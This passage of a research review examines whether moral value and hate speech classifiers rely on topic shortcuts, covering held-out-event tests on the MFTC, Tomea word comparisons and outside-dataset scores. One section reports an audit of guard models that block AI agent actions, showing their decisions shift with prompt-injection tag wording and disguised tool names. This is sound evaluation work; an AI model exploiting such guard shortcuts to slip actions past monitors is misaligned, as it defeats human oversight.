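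Standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy across their collections with the first method, 63.8% with the second and 68.9% with the oracle. The choice of validation method had a much larger effect on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label but the link reverses in one domain. With the oracle, a training method designed to ignore unstable cues scored 70.2%, against 58.5% for standard training. When validation used only the training domains, that method scored 51.8% and standard training 52.0%, so its apparent advantage had come from using the test domain for validation.

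Another option is to reserve one whole domain for choosing settings and a different one for testing. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tries this, and Koh and colleagues do the same in WILDS. This is practical with hundreds of domains, but with the MFTC's seven parts it leaves only five for training. Hiding each training part in turn keeps all six, but requires 7 × 6 = 42 training runs for every combination of settings the researcher tries.

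### Why the score falls

If the classifier scores lower on the held-out event, part of the drop may come from how F1 is calculated. If a classifier catches 80% of fairness posts in every event and wrongly flags 10% of the others, its F1 is 0.86 in the protest, where 60% of posts carry the label, and 0.59 in the storm, where 10% do. This difference comes entirely from label shift, the change in the share of posts that carry the label.

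Real data show the same effect. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020) tests classifiers that look for paragraphs the US government may withhold because they record internal deliberation. It tests each classifier on one topic after training it on all the others. One classifier has nearly the same F1 on health (55) and tax proposals (54), but labelling every paragraph positive would score 38 on health and 55 on tax. The classifier has therefore learned something useful for health and apparently nothing for tax. On drugs it scores 25, about half what labelling every paragraph positive would score.

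A fall can also reflect a change in what the texts mean. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in a model's average error into two parts:

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

Here ℓ is the error on one text, 0 stands for the old domain and 1 for the new one. Z₀ is the expected error on a given text if people label it as they did in the old domain, and Z₁ is the same under the new domain's labelling. The first bracket is therefore the error added by the change in texts. The last term is the error added when the same text deserves, or receives, a different label, as when Freddie Gray's name changes its moral meaning or new annotators have different labelling habits.

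The formula is exact, but its parts are hard to estimate when the two domains are different events. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) points out that one can compare how two domains are labelled only on inputs that occur in both. Posts about a protest, for example, overlap very little with posts about a storm.

A more practical approach is to rule out the competing causes one by one:

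| Other cause of a lower score | Control |
|---|---|
| A different label rate | Compare AUC inside the held-out domain, and print the score for labelling everything positive |
| Harder texts or noisier labels | Test a second model on the same texts after training it partly on that domain |
| Fewer training examples | Give both models training sets of the same size |
| Different annotators | Have the same people label a sample from every domain |

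Koh and colleagues designed the second control, which keeps the test examples fixed and changes the training data. They prefer this to comparing a model's score on the held-out domain with its score on new examples from the training domains, as many studies do. *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification* (2023), for example, trains a classifier without one topic and then tests it on both that topic and the remaining ones. Because the two scores come from different texts, a lower score on the held-out topic might only mean that the topic is harder. To test a detector of wheat heads on North American fields, Koh and colleagues trained one model on European images and another on a mixture that included North American ones. The first reached 49.6% and the second 63.3%, so the first model's lower score isn't simply due to the North American images being too hard.

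To apply the same control to the Baltimore tweets, one would reserve half of them for testing. One model trains on all 29,394 tweets in the other six parts of the corpus. A second trains on the same set, but with about 2,800 tweets replaced by the other half of the Baltimore tweets. If the second model has a higher F1 but the same AUC, it has mostly learned how often each label occurs in Baltimore. If its AUC is also higher, it has learned something about individual Baltimore tweets, but the comparison cannot show whether that is legitimate local knowledge or a narrower shortcut.

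#### When the score does not fall

A stable score on a new event doesn't rule out reliance on topic, because a shortcut such as "march" still works when the new event resembles the old ones. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a new domain can expose reliance on a shortcut in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* The link between the shortcut and the label has to change enough to lower the accuracy of models that use the shortcut. They argue that most leading benchmarks probably fail this requirement, because models with higher in-domain accuracy also tend to do better on the held-out data. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old associations.

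According to *Spawrious* (2023), the satellite images in one WILDS dataset have different label rates in Africa and elsewhere, but the test set contains later images rather than images in which this pattern reverses. A model could use the region as a clue in both periods, so the test may not show whether it does.

Averages can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched held-out data for subsets on which models with better in-domain accuracy do worse. They found coherent subsets like this in widely used benchmarks, sometimes covering more than half of the held-out set. Because they selected subsets that show this reversal, their results establish that the failures exist but not how common they are in ordinary use.

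A change of topic does not always lower performance much. Koh and colleagues left several datasets out of WILDS because performance barely fell, including one for classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative across product categories.

### How much seven domains can establish

The number of domains limits the conclusion more than the number of tweets does. WILDS has 323 camera traps in its wildlife dataset and 2,586 reviewers in its Amazon dataset, but only five hospitals in its tumour dataset. The MFTC has seven parts. Suppose that F1 falls by 10 points on average when each part is held out, with a standard deviation of 10 points across parts. A conventional 95% interval for the average fall on a new event would then be about 1 to 19 points. Explaining why F1 falls more on some events than on others is even harder, because a correlation across seven events must exceed 0.75 to reach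 the usual threshold for significance.

Even this interval is optimistic, because it treats the parts as a random sample of independent events. Hoover and colleagues chose them for their moral content, and three of the seven (Baltimore, Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter), with 44% of the tweets, concern the same controversy over race and policing. Holding out one of these leaves the other two in the training data, so a stricter test would hold out all three together. The seven results are also linked, because any two of the training sets share five of their six parts.

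When one domain is held out for testing, which domains remain in training can matter as much as which one is held out. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tests this on coloured digits, holding out a domain where the usual link between colour and label is reversed. Accuracy in that domain stayed far below the median when the added training domain had the usual link, but came much closer to it when the added domain also had the reversed link. A moral classifier trained on several high-fairness protests may therefore do badly on a low-fairness one, and adding a single low-fairness protest to the training data could recover much of the lost accuracy.

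Holding out an event removes it only from the labelled examples. Current classifiers start from language models pretrained on huge amounts of text, which probably includes plenty about Hurricane Sandy. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* raises this problem for image classifiers, where it is unclear whether better held-out scores come from better methods or stronger pretraining. A cleaner test for text classifiers uses events that happened after the language model's training data ended.

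### Changing the cue and keeping the label

All the tests so far compare different texts. In a paired edit, a researcher changes one cue in a text, leaves the rest alone and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. For example, to test for reliance on Hurricane Sandy, a researcher could take a tweet that praises volunteers and replace "Sandy" with the name of an obscure hurricane. The edited tweet still expresses care, so a different answer would suggest that the classifier relies on the name.

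Other methods examine the classifier without editing the text. Tomea, which Liscio, Araque and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the words that most influence moral value classifiers in different domains. Such a comparison can suggest which cues to edit.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, combine several of these tests in a three-level audit that checks whether a cue predicts the labels, whether it is associated with a classifier's decisions, and whether editing it changes those decisions. They apply the audit to guard models that approve or block the actions of AI agents (language models that act through software tools).

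#### Level 1: does the cue predict the labels?

One of Demirkiran and Ernstberger's datasets derives from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. The dataset contains 1,220 steps, 352 of them unsafe, from four domains. The researchers built a lookup table that classifies each step by its tool alone, without using the user's request. It predicts the label that was more common for that tool in the training data, or the most common label overall if the tool is unfamiliar. The table scored an F1 of 0.901 when training and test steps came from the same mixture of domains, and 0.495 with one domain held out.

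Most of that fall comes from tools missing from the table. Only 17% of the held-out steps used a tool that also appeared in another domain. The table labelled all the other steps "safe", which gave an F1 of zero on them. On the steps with familiar tools its F1 was 0.80, but labelling all of those steps unsafe would have scored 0.81. The entries from other domains therefore provided no useful information about the held-out steps. This confirms that a mixed split can reward memorising tool names, though it does not show that any actual guard memorises them.

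The unit of counting can similarly distort a score. In the dataset derived from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, harmful interactions contribute 7.3 steps on average and benign ones 1.7. TS-Guard, a model that screens tool use, has an F1 of 0.902 when every step counts equally and 0.719 when every interaction does. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases, rises slightly from 0.754 to 0.776, so the lower F1 does not mean the guard is worse at telling them apart. For comparison, labelling every step unsafe gives an F1 of 0.836.

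#### Level 2: is the cue associated with decisions?

AgentDojo's attack templates enclose planted text in "information" tags. These tags appear in every unsafe step and in 321 of the 868 safe ones. Among the safe steps, Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as a guard blocked 74% of those with the tags and 0.4% of those without. The gap was 10 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 4 for TS-Guard.

Steps with and without the tags also differ in the request, the history and the action, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of the tags. It is also reasonable for a guard to be stricter when its input includes text from an attacker.

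In AgentHarm, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of steps in which the same tool call, with the same arguments, was labelled safe in one context and unsafe in another. TS-Guard gave the unsafe versions an average risk score of 0.92 and the safe ones 0.41. The order did not reverse in any group, so the tool's name alone cannot account for TS-Guard's judgments.

#### Level 3: does editing the cue change decisions?

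For the last level, they selected 64 AgentDojo steps, half of them safe, and fixed the selection before running the new test. They made four edited versions of each step. The first reworded the tags to label the enclosed text as untrusted external content, the second replaced the tool's name with a meaningless code, and the third did both. The fourth was a placebo that changed only the spacing of the data format. Because Haiku and Luna can give different answers to the same input, each judged every version three times, in shuffled order.

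| Guard | After rewording the tags | After disguising the tool name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Blocks 8.3 points less often | Blocks 11.5 points more often |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No net change | Blocks 1.0 point more often |
| TS-Guard (compressed copy) | Changes 3 of 64 decisions | Changes 3 of 63 decisions |

The placebo lowered Haiku's blocking by 1.6 points. After subtracting this, the effects of the two edits were −6.8 and +13.0 points, with 95% ranges that exclude zero. Haiku still blocked every unsafe step, so the edits changed only its false alarms. One edit raised its measured accuracy from 73% to 82% and the other lowered it to 62%, although neither should affect whether an action is safe. Luna's results show why the third level is necessary. Luna had a 10-point association with the tags, but there was no net change when Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the tags.

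The results apply to these particular edits. Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose Haiku because it had the strongest association of the seven guards they screened, and the 64 steps are not a random sample. The reworded tags stayed in place and gave a more explicit warning, so the effect does not show how Haiku would behave without tags. A meaningless tool name might be a reasonable warning sign, and nobody independently checked that the original labels still fit the edited steps.

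That check matters even more for moral content, where changing the topic can change the judgement. Replacing one hurricane with another usually leaves the judgement the same, but replacing "Black Lives Matter" with "All Lives Matter" in a tweet about equal treatment may alter what its author is demanding, so a classifier that changes its answer could be right. Annotators who do not know which version is the original should therefore label both, and a changed answer can count as evidence of a shortcut only if the two versions receive the same label.

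## How well do moral value classifiers work on topics they have not seen?

When Hoover and colleagues released the MFTC in 2020, they published baseline scores for several kinds of classifier, but they did not hold out a topic. They trained and tested each classifier within each of the corpus's seven parts separately, and then on all seven pooled. In both cases they used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the tweets into tenths, trained on nine and tested on the other, and repeated this until they had tested on every tenth. They merged each virtue with its vice, and added an easier task, telling tweets with any moral label from nonmoral ones.

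The best classifier tested was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a tweet one word at a time. Its F1 varied widely even on topics it had been trained on. In the Black Lives Matter tweets, it was 0.88 for fairness and 0.87 for loyalty, but fairness was only 0.10 in the hurricane tweets and loyalty only 0.26 in the election tweets.

Differences in label rates explain some of this variation. This is easiest to see in the moral-or-nonmoral task, where the score a classifier would get by labeling every tweet moral can be calculated from the corrected label counts.

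| Part | Share of moral tweets | F1 for calling every tweet moral | F1 of the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 61% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Baltimore | 32% | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Black Lives Matter | 70% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Davidson | 7% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Election | 53% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| #MeToo | 68% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Sandy | 71% | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| All seven pooled | 51% | 0.68 | 0.80 |

In three of the seven parts, labeling every tweet moral gives almost the same F1 as the network. The network had still learned something, since its precision in the #MeToo part was 0.78, while 68% of tweets flagged at random would be moral. Its pooled score is clearly higher than that of labeling every tweet moral, but a classifier can also raise its pooled score by detecting that a tweet comes from the Davidson part, where hardly any tweets are moral. Two simpler classifiers that counted words from moral dictionaries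 scored 0.61 and 0.66 on the pooled corpus, lower than labeling every tweet moral.

### One event held out at a time

In 2022, Liscio and colleagues tested BERT on each of the corpus's seven parts after training it in four ways: on the other six parts, on that part alone, on the other six followed by that part, and on all seven mixed together. They removed links and user names from the tweets but did not list hashtag removal among their cleaning steps. Each cell below gives micro F1 and then macro F1, out of 100, for the part named on the left.

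| Tested on | Trained on the other six | Trained on that part alone | Trained on all seven | Always "nonmoral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 63.7 / 57.9 | 68.0 / 56.8 | 69.9 / 67.0 | 37.9 / 5.1 |
| Baltimore | 63.2 / 29.2 | 71.4 / 23.5 | 71.2 / 34.7 | 64.8 / 7.4 |
| Black Lives Matter | 76.1 / 75.3 | 84.4 / 84.6 | 83.9 / 85.2 | 28.3 / 4.2 |
| Davidson | 83.9 / 8.7 | 92.2 / 9.0 | 90.4 / 9.3 | 92.2 / 8.7 |
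| Election | 63.4 / 54.8 | 70.9 / 52.6 | 71.1 / 62.3 | 44.5 / 5.7 |
| #MeToo | 54.3 / 51.3 | 59.4 / 55.9 | 61.4 / 59.3 | 27.9 / 4.4 |
| Sandy | 49.2 / 38.6 | 65.3 / 44.6 | 66.3 / 55.6 | 26.4 / 4.0 |
| Average | 64.8 / 45.1 | 73.1 / 46.7 | 73.5 / 53.3 | 46.0 / 5.6 |

Classifiers trained on the other six parts scored an average of 8.7 points lower in micro F1 and 8.2 points lower in macro F1 than classifiers trained on all seven, on the same test tweets. Micro F1 fell in every part, by 6 to 8 points in six of them and by 17 in the hurricane tweets. If the seven parts were a random sample of events, a 95% interval for the average fall would run from about 5 to 12 points.

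Hurricane Sandy is the only natural disaster in the corpus. Its tweets are labeled care more often than the others (22% vs. 5%) and nonmoral less often (29% vs. 52%). A classifier that has learned the label rates of the other six parts will therefore label too few Sandy tweets as care, even if it can still rank them by how much care they express. Zangari and colleagues found similar losses in classifiers trained on two social media datasets and tested on a third, and they attribute those losses to such differences in label rates. But Liscio and colleagues report only F1, which can fall because label rates differ or because the classifier doesn't recognize unfamiliar expressions of care. An AUC for the held-out Sandy tweets would show how much of the 17-point loss comes from each.

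The held-out classifier had a lower micro F1 on the Baltimore and Davidson parts than the rule that labels everything "nonmoral", so Liscio and colleagues say that generalisation fails there.

BERT's pretraining raised its scores on familiar and unfamiliar events by about the same amount, so it did not narrow the gap between them. Liscio and colleagues repeated the experiment with an LSTM and with fastText, a classifier that builds words up from fragments of their spelling. On held-out parts of familiar events, the LSTM averaged 56.1 micro F1, fastText 57.5 and BERT 64.8. On events the models had not seen, the scores were 7.2, 8.9 and 8.7 points lower, respectively.

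### Evidence against a topic-only explanation

The held-out model, trained on about 30,000 tweets about other events, has an average macro F1 of 45.1, nearly as high as the 46.7 of a model trained only on thousands of tweets about the target event. The held-out model has the higher macro F1 on the All Lives Matter, Baltimore and election parts. Its training data includes more examples of the rarer labels. For example, the All Lives Matter part contains 40 tweets labelled "betrayal", while the other six parts contain 1,471. Macro F1 gives betrayal the same weight as the nonmoral label, so better performance on rare labels can make up for not having seen the target event. On micro F1, where common labels dominate, the locally trained model is well ahead, at 73.1 against 64.8.

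The two scores are therefore close because the models have different disadvantages, and the event may still matter. Training on all seven parts raises macro F1 to 53.3, so each kind of data supplies something the other lacks.

Still, a model that had learned only to recognise events would probably score far below 45.1. It could not distinguish between tweets about a new event, so its best macro F1 would come from giving every tweet all eleven labels, which would score about 16 on average across the seven parts. Topic could raise the score somewhat, because tweets within an event differ in subject and some events share themes such as policing. But topic seems unlikely to raise it to 45, or to 75 in the Black Lives Matter part.

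The types of error also suggest that the held-out model does not rely on subject matter. Only 3% of its errors confuse a virtue with its own vice, such as fairness with cheating. Tweets on the two sides of a foundation often concern the same subjects, so a model relying on subject matter should confuse them more often. However, errors are harder to justify on an unseen event. The share of BERT's mistakes on the target part that matched no annotator's label was 26% when it had trained on all seven parts and 40% when it had trained on only the other six.

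### Training on a single event

Liscio and colleagues also trained on one part and tested on the other six. The average was 53.3 micro F1 and 30.7 macro F1, against 45.9 and 5.9 for always answering "nonmoral". Some pairs did much better than others:

| Trained on | Tested on | Micro / macro F1 | Same test after training on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Lives Matter | All Lives Matter | 64.1 / 53.6 | 63.7 / 57.9 |
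| Black Lives Matter | Election | 65.2 / 49.7 | 63.4 / 54.8 |
| Baltimore | Black Lives Matter | 36.0 / 17.6 | 76.1 / 75.3 |
| #MeToo | Davidson | 49.9 / 6.0 | 83.9 / 8.7 |
| Election | Sandy | 47.3 / 30.8 | 49.2 / 38.6 |

On the All Lives Matter tweets, a classifier trained only on the Black Lives Matter part scores as high on micro F1 as one trained on six parts together. The two movements argued about the same events, and the paper does not report a stricter test that holds out both movements and the Baltimore protests at once.

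A model trained on the Baltimore tweets does poorly on the Black Lives Matter tweets, even though both sets cover the same subject. Two-thirds of the Baltimore tweets are nonmoral, so the model has probably learned to apply that label too often.

The #MeToo model makes the opposite mistake on the Davidson tweets. Always answering "nonmoral" there would give a micro F1 of 92.2, and every other model trained on a single part scores at least 79. The #MeToo part has by far the most tweets labelled "degradation", while the Davidson part consists of vulgar tweets that annotators mostly found nonmoral. The model probably learned to treat crude sexual language as degradation, which may be reasonable for tweets about sexual misconduct but fails badly on casual swearing.

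A small labeled sample from the new topic helps a great deal. Liscio and colleagues first trained on six parts and then continued training on a tenth of the seventh, roughly 500 tweets. This raised the average score on the new part by 7 points of micro F1 and 6 of macro F1, closing about three-quarters of the gap between the six-part model and one trained on all the data. However, it also lowered scores on the original six parts by 4 points of micro F1 and 7 of macro F1, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

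When the second stage included most of the new part, average macro F1 on the original six parts fell from 66.1 to 54.9. The drop was largest when the new part was Davidson, from 66.4 to 41.9. Missed moral content also rose from an average of 26% of the errors on the original parts to 39%. Both results are consistent with the model adopting the newest event's label rates, although it may also have lost some of its ability to recognize moral language.

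### Comparing what classifiers learn from different events

Scores alone do not reveal which words a classifier uses. Liscio and colleagues published Tomea in 2023 to compare those words between domains.

It starts with SHAP, a technique that divides credit for a prediction among the words of a text. SHAP removes words in different combinations and records how the predicted probability of a label changes when a given word is put back. For a tweet of *k* words, the impact of word *w* is

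φ(*w*) = Σ_S [ |S|! (*k* − |S| − 1)! / *k*! ] × [ f(S ∪ {*w*}) − f(S) ],

where S runs over every subset of the other words and f is the classifier's output when only those words remain. The factor in the first bracket makes this an average over all the orders in which one could add the words. Tomea then sums each word's impact over all tweets in the domain, merges forms such as "protect" and "protected", and converts the totals to z-scores (the number of standard deviations above or below the mean). The result is a list of words and impacts for each moral value in each domain.

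To compare domains A and B on one value, Liscio and colleagues take the *n* words that occur in both lists and compute

m(A, B) = (1/*n*) × √( Σ_w [ i_A(*w*) − i_B(*w*) ]² ),

where i_A(*w*) is the word's normalised impact in domain A. The overall distance combines the ten values:

d(A, B) = √( m₁² + m₂² + … + m₁₀² ).

For All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter, the ten m-distances, multiplied by 100, range from 1.10 for purity to 1.85 for subversion, and d is 4.64. Across all pairs, d ranges from 4.62 to 6.84, and the lowest value is for the election and the hurricane, which have little subject matter in common.

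Liscio and colleagues divide by *n* to reward a large shared vocabulary, so d partly measures how many words two domains have in common. The square root of a sum over *n* words grows roughly with √*n*, so dividing it by *n* makes the distance shrink as the shared vocabulary grows. If one pair of domains shares 1,000 words and another shares 4,000, and the impacts differ equally on average, the second pair's distance is half the first pair's.

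#### What the words suggest

Some words that a moral classifier ought to use have a large impact in more than one domain. "Equality" scores 21.9 for fairness in the All Lives Matter tweets and 27.7 in the Black Lives Matter tweets, and "fraudulent" is similarly important for cheating in both.

The impact of other words varies widely between topics. "Treason" scores 2.6 for betrayal in the All Lives Matter tweets and 24.6 in the Black Lives Matter tweets. "Brotherhood" scores 26.9 for purity in the All Lives Matter tweets and 8.3 in the Black Lives Matter tweets. "Embarrassing" has a strong link to degradation in the Baltimore tweets (27.2) and none in the hurricane tweets (−0.1). Liscio and colleagues take these differences as a sign that moral language depends on the domain.

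Sparse labels could explain some of these differences more simply. The All Lives Matter part has only 40 betrayal tweets, and the Baltimore part only 28 degradation tweets, so a few posts can determine a word's measured impact. Tomea also adds up a word's impact over tweets, so a common word gets a larger total than a rare one with the same effect per use. The comparison can show that two classifiers weight "treason" differently, but not whether the word means something different in the two debates.

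Human judgements agree moderately with Tomea's distances. Liscio and colleagues showed 159 crowd workers the ten most influential words for a value in each of three domains and asked whether the first domain's list was more like the second's or the third's. The workers' answers had an average correlation of 0.4 with the distances. The correlation reached 0.74 for fairness but was −0.05 for purity.

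#### A test on topics the models had already seen

Liscio and colleagues' main quantitative result is a correlation of −0.79 between domain distance (d) and macro F1 across domains, which they take to mean that classifiers transfer better between similar domains. But the classifiers had already seen the domains they were tested on. Each of the seven models was trained on six parts of the MFTC and then on the seventh, and the "out-of-domain" tests used the first six.

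The model trained last on the hurricane tweets scored 88.0 on the Black Lives Matter tweets, higher than the 85.3 that the model trained last on Black Lives Matter scored on new tweets from that part. In all seven parts, the best "out-of-domain" score is higher than the score of the part's own model. In the 2022 experiments, a model trained only on the hurricane tweets had scored 37.2 on Black Lives Matter. The later scores therefore measure how much a model retains of what it learned about one event after further training on another.

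The single-part models in the 2022 paper were tested on events absent from their training data, so their scores can be used to correct the comparison. Replacing the contaminated scores with these 42 macro F1 scores gives a rank correlation with d of about −0.84. Tomea's distances therefore do track transfer to unseen events, even though the original test was flawed.

Much of that correlation comes from the Baltimore and Davidson parts, which are far from all the others, and classifiers transfer badly both to and from them. Without these two parts, the correlation weakens to about −0.4, based on only five events. Researchers can probably use Tomea to tell when a new domain is very unlike the old ones, but there is little evidence that it helps them choose between several plausible training topics.

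### Tests outside the training corpora

A harder test moves to a different kind of text altogether. Mformer, by Nguyen and colleagues, consists of five classifiers, one per foundation, built on the language model RoBERTa. They trained it on the combined tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences, and then applied it unchanged to four outside datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | AUC across the five foundations |
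|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | 115 short descriptions of someone violating one foundation | 0.75–0.95 |
| Arguments | 320 arguments from online debate sites | 0.81–0.86 |
| Social Chemistry | 29,000 everyday rules of conduct | 0.70–0.80 |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | 11,000 rules of conduct drawn from chatbot replies | 0.65–0.75 |

The vignettes are an especially good test of whether a classifier relies on topic. In one, a politician uses federal money to extend his home. The hashtags and named events in the MFTC don't help classify such a sentence, so a classifier that had learned only those would score close to 0.5. Mformer scored 0.95 for authority. Its weakest result was 0.75 for loyalty, partly because it confused loyalty with authority, as in a vignette about a head cheerleader who boos her own school's team.

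These figures don't measure how much accuracy Mformer lost on data from outside its training datasets, because the datasets evidently also differ in difficulty and label quality. Mformer's AUC was higher on the outside arguments than on new sentences from the news collection it was trained on, where it ranged from 0.71 to 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues suspect label noise in the two sets of rules. For example, Mformer gave "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war" a high score for fairness, but the dataset does not label it that way.

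Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, tested whether a larger model would transfer better by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 of Mformer's training examples. The fine-tuned model beat Mformer in 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and foundation. However, fine-tuning on just 50 or 300 examples often made the model worse on the outside datasets, particularly for loyalty and sanctity. Prompting the model with no training examples gave the best result in 12 of the 20 combinations.

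#### The best scores in 2026

The newest comparison comes from *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026), published in September. Its classifier, CHARM, adapts Llama-3.1-8B. Fu and Rizoiu trained it on 30% of the tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences, plus the multilingual tweets of MFTCXplain, which come with hate speech labels and highlighted passages that justify the moral labels. CHARM also receives scores from a dictionary of words about cooperation.

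The table gives AUC followed by macro F1 on the same four outside datasets and on HateBR, a collection of Brazilian Instagram comments. It includes *MoralBERT* (2024), an earlier BERT classifier trained on the MFTC. The last row shows the F1 from assigning all five labels to every text.

| Classifier | Arguments | Social Chemistry | Moral Integrity | Vignettes | HateBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
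| CHARM | 0.87 / 0.54 | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.89 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.87 / 0.49 | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.96 / 0.69 | 0.78 / 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.85 / – | 0.73 / – | 0.73 / – | 0.92 / – | – |
| Mformer | 0.86 / 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.70 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.31 |
| MoralBERT | 0.77 / 0.47 | 0.70 / 0.37 | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.80 / 0.32 | 0.54 / 0.24 |
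| Every label | 0.50 / 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.50 / 0.28 |

The best AUC on unfamiliar English text now ranges from 0.75 to 0.96, depending on the dataset. F1 scores are much weaker. The best F1 on the Moral Integrity Corpus is 0.51, compared with 0.37 for giving every text every label, and on HateBR, MoralBERT scores lower than giving every text every label would. A classifier can rank texts fairly well and still have poor cut-offs for a new source, where the label rates differ.

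Differences of a few hundredths between these scores mean little. The AUCs for Mformer come from Chen and colleagues, whose average AUC of 0.86 on the arguments equals the top of the range that Nguyen and colleagues reported for individual foundations. In Fu and Rizoiu's cross-validation on the vignettes, CHARM had an F1 of 0.54, well below the 0.67 in the main comparison, although the AUC was the same. HateBR is closer to CHARM's training data than to Mformer's, because CHARM was trained on MFTCXplain, which contains Portuguese tweets. When Fu and Rizoiu left that corpus out of training, CHARM's AUC on HateBR fell from 0.82 to 0.69.

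They also left out each of the other training corpora in turn. CHARM's AUC on the held-out corpus fell from 0.87 to 0.55 for the MFTC tweets, from 0.91 to 0.55 for the Reddit comments, and from 0.83 to 0.52 for the news sentences. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that CHARM is little better than chance at detecting moral language outside its training sources.

Removing the Reddit comments from training also cut CHARM's AUC to 0.66 on the MFTC and 0.64 on the news sentences, although CHARM still trained on both. Unfamiliar topics cannot explain those losses. MoralBERT, which trained only on tweets, reaches 0.79 on the Reddit comments, while CHARM without Reddit data reaches 0.55. Something in CHARM's training seems to go wrong when a large corpus is missing. One possible cause is its second stage, which trains only on MFTCXplain. CHARM's score on that corpus rose each time Fu and Rizoiu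 removed one of the three large ones.

Fu and Rizoiu also tested CHARM on a later event, the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Three annotators labelled 100 tweets from March and April 2020 without seeing CHARM's predictions, and its AUC against their majority labels was 0.84. This is encouraging, but the pandemic may not have been entirely new to the model, since most of its Reddit data dates from 2020 and early 2021. Fu and Rizoiu also chose the tweets to cover a range of CHARM's predictions, which can make the two classes easier to separate than in an ordinary sample.

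## What topic shortcuts have been found in detectors of hate speech and abuse?

Abuse, like moral judgement, is rare in a random sample of posts. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Researchers who need thousands of examples therefore use search terms to find them, so the abuse they collect is concentrated on particular subjects. The best-documented case is a dataset published by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy in 2016. They collected tweets containing any of 17 words or phrases that they expected to accompany hate, and labelled about 16,000 of them as racist, sexist or neither. By 2019 their dataset was the most frequently used in the field.

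### Football as a sign of abuse

Wiegand and colleagues noticed that classifiers scored suspiciously well on this dataset. They distinguish explicit abuse, which contains at least one word from a list of abusive words, from implicit abuse, such as "i havent had an intelligent conversation with a woman". Implicit abuse has fewer obvious cues, so datasets with a lot of it should be harder to classify. To compare six datasets, they merged each one's labels into "abusive" and "not abusive" and trained the same simple classifier, fastText, on each. The last column below gives the best score on each dataset from a classifier trained on one of the other five.

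| Dataset | Source | Abusive posts | Share of abuse that is explicit | F1, trained on the same dataset | Best F1, trained on another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | 10% | 77% | 88.2 | 84.7 |
| Founta | Twitter | 14% | 76% | 87.3 | 85.8 |
| Razavi | Mixed | 32% | 65% | 83.3 | 76.2 |
| Warner | Mixed | 14% | 51% | 71.8 | 66.1 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | 35% | 44% | 80.5 | 64.8 |
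| Kumar | Facebook | 58% | 33% | 70.4 | 62.5 |

In-domain scores fall as abuse becomes less explicit, except on Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which also has the largest gap between the last two columns (15.7 points, about twice the next largest). The creators of the first three datasets started with something close to a random sample and added more posts that were likely to be abusive, while those of the other three chose the subjects.

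To find out what the classifier might be using, Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with abuse. PMI compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(*w*, abusive) = log₂ [ P(*w* and abusive) / (P(*w*) × P(abusive)) ] = log₂ [ P(abusive | *w*) / P(abusive) ].

Suppose a word appears in 200 tweets, 190 of them abusive, in a dataset where 35.3% of all tweets are abusive. Its PMI with the abusive class is log₂(0.95 / 0.353) ≈ 1.43. A word that appears at the same rate in both classes has a PMI of 0, and the maximum for the abusive class is log₂(1 / 0.353) ≈ 1.50. In the invented protest and storm example, "march" has a PMI of 0.73 with the fairness label in the pooled posts and 0 within each event. PMI doesn't account for how common a word is, so a word that occurs in only three tweets, all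 abusive, also has the maximum PMI.

In the Founta dataset, the ten words with the highest PMI are all swear words, slurs or insults. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, the top ten include "commentator", "football", "announcer", "sport" and "driver". Wiegand and colleagues trace this to a large number of tweets about whether women are fit to be football commentators. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) instead links most of the sexist tweets to debates over an Australian television show. Both accounts attribute much of the sexist content to narrow topics.

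The other datasets built around chosen subjects have similar problems. "Hollywood" and "CBS" are among the most predictive words in the Warner dataset, because of the prejudice that Jews control the American media. In the Kumar dataset, ordinary Arabic first names correlate strongly with abuse.

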